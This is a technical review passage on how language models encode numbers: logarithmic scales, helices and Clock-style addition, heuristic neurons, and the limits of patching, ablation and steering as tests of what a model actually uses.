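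Between 4 and 20, the logarithm still described the distances well, with a best rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.93 depending on the model. Between 70 and 130, the best correlation was only 0.14 to 0.44, and adding the constant raised it to between 0.32 and 0.68. A jump of the same size would be larger relative to the logarithmic distances in the higher range, which are small because 130 is less than twice 70.

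Tokenization can't be the whole cause of the jump between 9 and 10, because the jump also appears in Llama 3, which has a single token for each number. Numbers in these models seem to follow a compressed line with breaks, and a test spanning three orders of magnitude will mostly detect the line's overall shape, not the breaks.

### Chance behaviour on durations and distances

Logarithmic distances between activations did not guarantee that a model could compare sizes. Cacioli asked the models to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama answered 78.5% correctly. Its accuracy rose with the ratio between the quantities, from 75.2% when the larger was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller, which is consistent with Weber's law. Mistral answered 74.8% correctly, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference.

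On durations and distances, both models scored between 47% and 50%, which is chance. This result is hard to interpret because the questions mixed units. For example, a model had to compare a year with 200 days. Equal quantities in different units had less similar activations than different quantities in the same unit. The preregistration called for switching to single units in that case, but Cacioli did not run that version.

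In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two quantities in mixed units was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart on a logarithmic scale and dropped when they were close.

The models did not seem to convert both quantities to a common scale before comparing them. In Qwen3 4B, the true logarithmic difference between two lengths explained 69% of the variance in the model's preference, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. These cues conflict for pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and such pairs produced most of the errors. A logarithmic arrangement of the numbers could help the model judge which number is larger without giving it the actual length.

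Cacioli also reports that Mistral scored 50.0% when comparing ordinary numbers such as 47 and 83, and attributes this to the model not using its representation of size. However, Mistral scored above 97% on the numerical comparisons he used for patching, and at least 99.9% in his later study. The prompt is therefore a more likely cause.

### Patching the direction for size

To test whether the models use the logarithmic direction, Cacioli added multiples of it to the activations and measured the change in the probability of the answer. The preregistered test used ordinary numbers and failed because the models were already so accurate that there was little room for change. He then repeated the test with the harder expressions as an exploratory analysis.

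| Layer | Average change in probability | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

At Llama's layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, patching along the direction had barely more effect than patching along a random one. The paper gives two different values for that layer, but this holds for both. At layer 5, where the pattern was weaker, the effect was specific to the direction and varied steadily with the size of the patch, but it was less than 3 percentage points.

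The direction is uncertain because it came from the ridge probe, which had far more weights than numbers to fit. The check against the first principal component makes the direction plausible but doesn't show that later layers use it.

The model may still use size even though the effect at late layers is weak. Zhu and colleagues found that patching the number tokens in Mistral changed its sums mainly before layer 14, and that from about layer 20 only the last token mattered. By then, the necessary information about the numbers had presumably moved to the last token, so a late patch at the number tokens would have little effect even if the model had used the numbers' size earlier.

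The length of the patch may also contribute. In his later study, Cacioli patched a direction for digit count, and the effect on Llama's confidence fell from 0.621 at layer 5 to 0.018 at layer 16. He made the patch's length proportional to that of the probe's weight vector. A probe needs smaller weights when activations lie further apart, so if the activations for different numbers spread out at later layers, the patch became shorter there even though a longer one was needed.

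### Why small numbers might get more room

The proposed cause of the compression is that small numbers are far more common in text, so a model gains more from telling 3 from 4 than from telling 803 from 804. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) derives the best scale for an idealised case. Suppose that a model stores n as a single coordinate φ(n) between 0 and 1 and reads it with a fixed amount of noise. The slope φ′(n) then determines how well it can distinguish numbers near n. If p(n) is the frequency of n, the task is to maximise

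∫ p(n) log φ′(n) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1

At the maximum, p(n)/φ′(n) is the same for every n, so the slope φ′(n) is proportional to the frequency p(n). φ(n) is then the share of all number occurrences that are at most n. If frequency falls as 1/n, the slope is also proportional to 1/n, and φ(n) is proportional to log n.

Cacioli's exponent of −0.77 for the frequency of numbers comes from about 6 million whole numbers in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. With this exponent, the derivation gives a coordinate that grows as n^0.23. On that scale, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is about 1.7 times the gap from 10 to 100.

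The models compress numbers more strongly than the n^0.23 curve predicted from frequency, which has a gap ratio of 1.7. The exponent of 0.01 that Cacioli measured corresponds to a ratio of 1.02, and all six ratios from principal component analysis in *Number Representations in LLMs* are below 1.7. The difference is subtle, since n^0.23 and log n have a correlation of 0.98 for log-uniform numbers between 1 and 1,000, but it suggests that frequency isn't the only cause. Digit count could add to the compression, and the prediction treats an activation with thousands of entries as one coordinate with fixed noise, which is a poor description.

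The assumption of fixed noise also looks doubtful. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) finds that a number's activations vary less when the number is large. Along the main axis, the spread scaled with size with an exponent between −0.17 and −0.42. Noise proportional to size, a pattern known from human and animal judgements, would have an exponent of 1. The paper suggests that frequent numbers occur in more varied contexts, which would spread out their activations. The spread had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the logarithm of frequency, but frequency and size are closely related in this range.

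The evidence that number frequency causes the compression is correlational, as Cacioli acknowledges. He observed one distribution of numbers and one kind of geometry, and OpenWebText is only a stand-in for Llama's and Mistral's training text. A causal test would require training models on text with altered number frequencies. If frequency causes the compression, making all numbers up to 1,000 equally common should make the scale more linear.

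### Numbers as strings

Two numbers can also be similar because they look alike. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to explain the ratings with edit distance and with a logarithmic distance,

d = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

For positive numbers, the logarithmic distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. On average, it explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with |x − y| lowered the combined figure to 57%.

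Writing the numbers in the prompt as str(…), which marks text in programming languages, lowered the logarithmic distance's share to 41% and raised edit distance's share to 31%. A model may therefore arrange the same numbers differently in different contexts.

Marjieh and colleagues found a similar mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one linear probe to predict the logarithmic distance between the two numbers in a prompt and another to predict their edit distance. The first probe's output had a correlation of 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The second probe's output had a correlation of 0.53 with logarithmic distance and 0.65 with edit distance. Some of this mixing is unavoidable because the two distances are related. For example, 5 and 500 are far apart by both measures.

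String similarity can also cause wrong answers. The researchers asked which of two concentrations, 685 or 791, was closer to 785. A model that relied on shared digits would choose 685. Llama 3.1 8B made this kind of error in 37% of three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit cases, while GPT-4o made it in less than 1% of cases at either length.

Edit distance alone can't produce a number line, because it puts every pair of single digits at the same distance. It could account for part of a logarithmic pattern over a wide range, where longer numbers differ from short ones in more characters. The regression in Cacioli's first study included digit count but not edit distance, so it doesn't show how large that part is.

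### Several patterns in one vector

A logarithmic number line doesn't exclude periodic features, because an activation can hold both in separate directions. Suppose that three perpendicular directions hold

(2 log₁₀ n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

A linear probe can recover log n, the cosine and the sine exactly. The distance between two numbers combines their separation along the logarithmic direction and on the circle.

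| Pair | Logarithmic part | Circular part | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 43 and 53 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 43 and 48 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 430 and 480 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each method recovers a different part of this vector. For the numbers from 1 to 999, the logarithmic direction has a variance of about 0.75 and each direction of the circle has a variance of 0.5, so the first principal component is a logarithmic number line. A circular probe recovers the last digit. A probe for n itself would reach an R² of about 0.75 from the logarithm alone. If the vector also had a separate direction for every digit in every place, n would be an exact weighted sum of those directions, and a linear probe could recover both n and log n perfectly.

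Finding one of these patterns is therefore not evidence against the others. Štefánik and colleagues found that results also depended on the decoding method. A sinusoidal probe recovered numbers accurately, while a general-purpose tool for decoding activations greatly underestimated how well they could be recovered.

Cacioli planned to test for periodic features only if his three formulas explained less than 20% of the variance at most layers. That never happened, so he did not run the test. However, a good logarithmic fit provides little evidence about periodic features, because even an R² of 0.88 leaves 12% of the variance unexplained.

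His 26 numbers would also have been a poor choice for such a test. Every number above 15 in the set ends in 0, so all of them share one point on a circle of period 10. In 120 of the 325 pairs, both numbers are multiples of 10, so the circle adds nothing to the distance between them. Numbers such as 43, 48 and 53 would reveal the circle.

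## Testing whether the model uses the encoded function

A probe can recover a number's logarithm, last digit and exact value from the same activation, but later layers may use only one of these, or none. Even a perfect probe score can't show which ones they use, because probing leaves the model's computation unchanged. In a stronger test, researchers build an artificial activation from the function alone, insert it into a run on a different number, and measure how far the model's answer moves towards the answer for the encoded number.

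### Patching with a fitted function

Suppose that a model adds 42 and 5, and a researcher suspects that it uses certain functions of the first number, a. The test has five steps:

1. Record the activation at the token for a, in one layer, for every a in the range.
2. Fit a reverse probe, h_a ≈ C·B(a), where B(a) lists the values of the functions and the matrix C holds one vector for each function.
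3. Run the model on a prompt with a different first number, such as 17 + 5.
4. During this run, replace the activation at 17 with C·B(42).
5. Measure how much the score for 47, the answer to 42 + 5, increases.

For comparison, the researcher repeats the run with the recorded activation for 42, which contains all the model's information at that point. If the fitted vector restores almost as much of the score, the functions preserve most of the information that later layers use for this task.

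### The helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark applied this test to GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right. They focused on GPT-J because its MLPs have a simpler structure. They stopped at 99 so that every answer would be a single token in all three models. The first principal component of GPT-J's activations also has a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

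Their B(a) consists of nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make a helix, and they also use the word for a line with four circles. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations, although the peak at 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361.

Before fitting, the activations were reduced from 4,096 entries to 100 principal components. This should lose no information for the first number, a. Because a comes before b in the prompt, its activation can't depend on b, so 100 values of a produce only 100 different activations.

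The table gives the increase in the correct answer's logit in GPT-J, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, at the best layer for each fit. "Circles" leaves out the linear term, "Components" keeps the first nine principal components of the real activation, and "Polynomial" uses the powers of *a* up to the ninth.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles | Components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
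| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the full effect, and the polynomial only 37%. The polynomial includes *a*, so in principle its vector identifies the number just as well as the helix does. Later layers therefore seem to depend specifically on the number's periodic form. The helix also restores more of the effect than the nine principal components, even though those come from the number's real activation and the helix predicts that activation from *a* alone. However, the principal components aren't the strongest possible baseline, because they capture the most variance, which need not be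 the most useful information.

The circles do almost as well without the linear term, but the model may still use that term, because a sine of period 100 overlaps heavily with *a* on this range. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the fitted vectors for these two functions pointed in similar directions.

The principal components outperform the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so the researchers conclude that the activations may contain further structure that these tasks require. On division, even the polynomial performs as well as the helix, which makes sense because the rounded answer depends mainly on the size of a.

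The results for a mod 2 show a weakness in the measure. A polynomial of degree nine changes direction at most eight times, so it can't separate odd from even numbers from 0 to 99, yet it restores 0.88 of 0.98. A higher logit does not always make an answer more likely, because the logits of other answers can rise too. Similarly, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing some individual neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average but did not improve accuracy. Reporting how often the patch changes the answer would avoid this problem.

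### Checks on the fit

To test for overfitting, the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the values of a and patched only with the other 20%. The helix and the circles still outperformed the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect. Nine functions are too few to fit 100 shuffled activations, since on average they would explain only about 8% of the variance.

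As a further check, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to all numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, …, 93 onto it. The points landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. They take this as evidence of a continuous curve. It is not evidence of a period, because any activations that change smoothly with the number would pass the same test.

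Removing the helix's directions from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This suggests that the model has no adequate substitute for them at that token. Removing nine principal components or nine random directions for comparison would show how much of the harm is specific to the helix.

### The Clock procedure

A helix for a shows how the model represents an input, but addition requires computing a + b. When all pairs of digits are equally common, a wave such as cos(2π(a + b)/10) is uncorrelated with any function of a alone or of b alone. If the activations at the last token encode such a wave, the model must have combined the two numbers.

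Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does this with the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described in a small transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to adding on several clock faces at once, each running at its own speed. Turning a hand by the angle for a and then by the angle for b leaves it at the angle for a + b. In GPT-J, the proposed procedure has four stages:

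1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Patching supports some stages more strongly than others. At some layers, a nine-function helix for a + b reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components did. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, and 11 of those 20 mainly carried the helices for a and b.

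To separate the last two stages, the researchers used path patching, which changes a component's input to one later part of the model and leaves its other connections alone. MLPs 14 to 18 affected the answer mostly through later components, while MLPs 19 to 27 affected it more directly. Individual neurons showed the same division, with earlier ones responding mainly to waves in a and b and later ones to waves in a + b. About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts correctly, and formulas made of lines and waves preserved roughly three quarters of these neurons' performance.

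The researchers suspect that GPT-J combines the first two helices into the third using the angle-addition identities given earlier for modular addition, but they could not find the multiplication this would require. *The Discrete-Log Clock* assigns this multiplication to the attention and MLP layers of its small transformer, which apply the identities to discrete logarithms. Other operations could produce the same helix in GPT-J, so the evidence for a helix of the sum is stronger than the evidence for how the model computes it. The fit for a + b was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers attribute to its gated MLPs.

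"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that representing numbers on circles makes the model's addition less sensitive to imprecision. A line fitted to GPT-J's representations of the numbers had an R² of 0.997, but the number read from it was still typically off by about 1.6. Adding positions along this line gave the correct result for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, whereas GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

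### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple patterns, none of which determines the answer alone, rather than by using a general algorithm or memorised answers. In Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, about 200 MLP neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the models' performance. Many of these neurons responded to a pattern such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of matching answers.

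An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one type of heuristic. The researchers then switched off the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that matched the type, and by less on other prompts. They also selected neurons for each prompt according to the heuristics that should apply to it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated heuristics.

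This is good evidence that the neurons respond selectively and that the model needs them. It is weaker evidence against Fourier features, which Nikankin and colleagues call "only a partial view" rather than a mistake. A neuron that responds when cos(2πn/10) exceeds 0.9 will respond to multiples of 10 and no other whole numbers, because the cosine is only 0.81 at the numbers on either side. Someone who saw only these responses would call the neuron a heuristic, even though its input is a cosine of n.

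The last stage of the Clock algorithm also resembles a bag of heuristics, because each frequency raises the logits of some answers and lowers those of others, and the order of these contributions doesn't matter. The two accounts differ about the earlier stages. If the model uses the Clock algorithm, neurons with the same period should jointly produce a vector at the correct angle for a + b, for every pair of numbers. A collection of unrelated rules would not necessarily produce such a vector.

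Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the list of heuristic types is also a human choice. They counted a neuron as an example of a type if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with those the type predicted. A wave might describe the same neuron equally well, so it would be more informative to fit both descriptions to each neuron and compare them on unseen prompts.

### Neurons grouped by period

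*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the evidence for both views and tries to connect them with a layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for the digit positions and confirms their role with interventions. Separate circuits are compatible with a helix, because waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 encode only the last digit. The paper concludes that a unified explanation is still missing.

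*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides the most direct test of whether neurons jointly produce the right angle. It first searched Llama 3.1 8B for a small subspace of the activation that controls the answer, using distributed alignment search. This method trains the subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. At the last token, a 16-dimensional subspace after the MLP in layer 18 controlled the sum in 96.6% of test pairs.

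They then looked for neurons in that MLP that write mainly to this subspace, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Most of that drop came from errors on large numbers, so the set may be missing some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the examples shown, the outputs of each group's neurons added up to a vector that pointed towards the correct sum on that group's circle. This is evidence that the neurons follow a shared procedure rather than unrelated rules, at least in this layer. Each neuron still has a narrow response pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues observed.

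Llama's gated MLPs may provide the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. For inputs a and b, if one reading contains a wave in a and the other a wave in b, the product is a term from the angle-addition identities. About 17 of the 28 neurons separated the two inputs in this way for months, weekdays and hours, but for ordinary addition, both readings in every neuron depended on both numbers.

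Patching between tasks gives further evidence that the subspace contains a sum. The researchers took the subspace's contents from "What is six months after August?" and inserted them into ordinary additions. The model then tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Across all month prompts, it produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting outputs exactly 100 too high as matches. It never output a month. Since 14 is neither in the question nor its final answer, the patch can't have worked by copying either.

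### What patching and ablation can establish

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching, whose results don't imply each other. Inserting an activation from a correct run into an altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting an activation from an altered run into a correct run tests whether the original activation was necessary, as does ablation.

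Suppose a model needs both the last digit and the approximate size of the first number. A researcher takes the waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 from 42 and inserts them into a run on 17 + 5. The first number now has the last digit of 42 and the approximate size of 17, so the model should treat it as 12 and answer 17. The score for 47, the answer to 42 + 5, would hardly rise, and a researcher who measured only that score would wrongly conclude that the model ignores these waves. If the answer changes to 17, the result is more specific than a successful patch of the whole helix, which changes every function of the number at once.

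Ablation can fail in the opposite case, when the model stores the last digit in more than one form. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components, which become active when the usual ones stop working. In one study they cite, these made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating an important component can make it look minor.

A drop in accuracy after ablation is ambiguous too. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, warns that patching, and especially zeroing activations, can produce states outside the model's normal range. Later layers may then fail because the state is unusual, not because they needed the missing information. Replacing the activation with its average is somewhat safer.

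A patch may also succeed for a reason other than the function the researcher had in mind. In the oscillator experiments, some models kept working with activations built from quantities they probably didn't use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context, and that a behaviour may depend on a subspace spread over several activations. It recommends combining patches with ablation, new prompts and patches of unrelated states. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. The helix results, for example, concern numbers below 100 that each occupy a single token.

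### Steering and the shape of a feature

Steering means adding a vector to an activation and measuring whether the output changes as predicted. Any large enough change will disturb a model, so the effect has to exceed that of random vectors of the same length. When Cacioli patched a logarithmic direction at the layer where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the effect barely exceeded that of random vectors.

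Random directions are a weak baseline in a large model. The activations for 100 numbers span at most 99 dimensions around their average. A random vector with 4,096 entries has, on average, only about 2% of its squared length in that space. Random directions chosen within the space would be a stronger baseline.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* steered the model by setting each circle to the angle for a chosen sum, such as 6 for June. The model's average output followed the target across the possible months. The experiments had no random baseline, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Steering was less reliable on single prompts. It worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January". Circles with the wrong periods, such as 7 or 12, would be a good additional control.

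To steer models that had given wrong answers, Štefánik and colleagues optimised an artificial activation until a sinusoidal probe decoded the correct result from it, then blended it with the model's own activation. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division, so later layers can use at least some of the information in a vector built to satisfy the probe. The figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best blend for each layer, operation and probe. They also supplied the correct answer, so the corrections are not evidence that the model had computed it.

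When steering along one direction fails, the model may still use the feature in a nonlinear way. For example, the last digit might be encoded as an angle on a circle of radius 1. Adding 1 along the cosine axis moves a number at 90 degrees to 45 degrees, but it only doubles the distance from the centre of a number at 0 degrees, without changing its angle. If later layers read the angle, the push affects only the first number. Averaged over all the digits, the increases and decreases in angle cancel. A fair test has to rotate the activation, which requires both the sine and the cosine directions.

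### Running the test for a logarithm

None of the studies of logarithmic encoding described earlier inserted a fitted logarithm into the model and compared its effect with that of other fitted functions. Ordinary addition would be a poor task for this comparison because the exact answer depends on the last digit. A polynomial of degree nine can closely approximate log(a + 1) on the numbers from 0 to 99, so the polynomial's gain of 3.09 suggests that a logarithm alone would restore little of GPT-J's addition.

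A better task is to ask whether n is larger than a second number, m. For n from 1 to 1,000, the researcher fits

h_n ≈ u·f(n) + g(n) + c

where g(n) contains the last-digit waves and the digit count, and f(n) is n, log n or a power such as n^0.23, the scale that the frequency of numbers in text would predict. To make the model treat 10 as 20, the researcher adds u·(f(20) − f(10)) and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The three scales predict steps of different lengths, shown here as shares of the distance between 1 and 1,000.

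| Change | n | n^0.23 | log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 to 200 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 50% | 19% | 10% |

The middle row barely distinguishes the scales, so the test needs numbers near both ends of the range. It should measure the switching point, the value of m at which the model stops calling n the larger number. If the patch uses the right scale, the switching point should move from 10 to 20. If the model's scale is logarithmic and a linear patch agrees with it at 1 and 1,000, the linear patch moves the switching point only from 10 to about 10.7. For the change from 500 to 1,000, it moves the switching point to about 16,000 instead of 1,000. Measuring the switching point also works when accuracy is already near its maximum, which was the problem in Cacioli's preregistered test.

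The fits should be tested on numbers held out from fitting and compared with shuffled fits and random directions. A separate test for digit count should patch 20 to 40 and 60 to 120. These are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, but only the second changes the number of digits. If both patches succeed without any change to the digit-count term, digit count alone can't explain the result. The patches should start in early layers, before the model has copied information about the number's size to later tokens.
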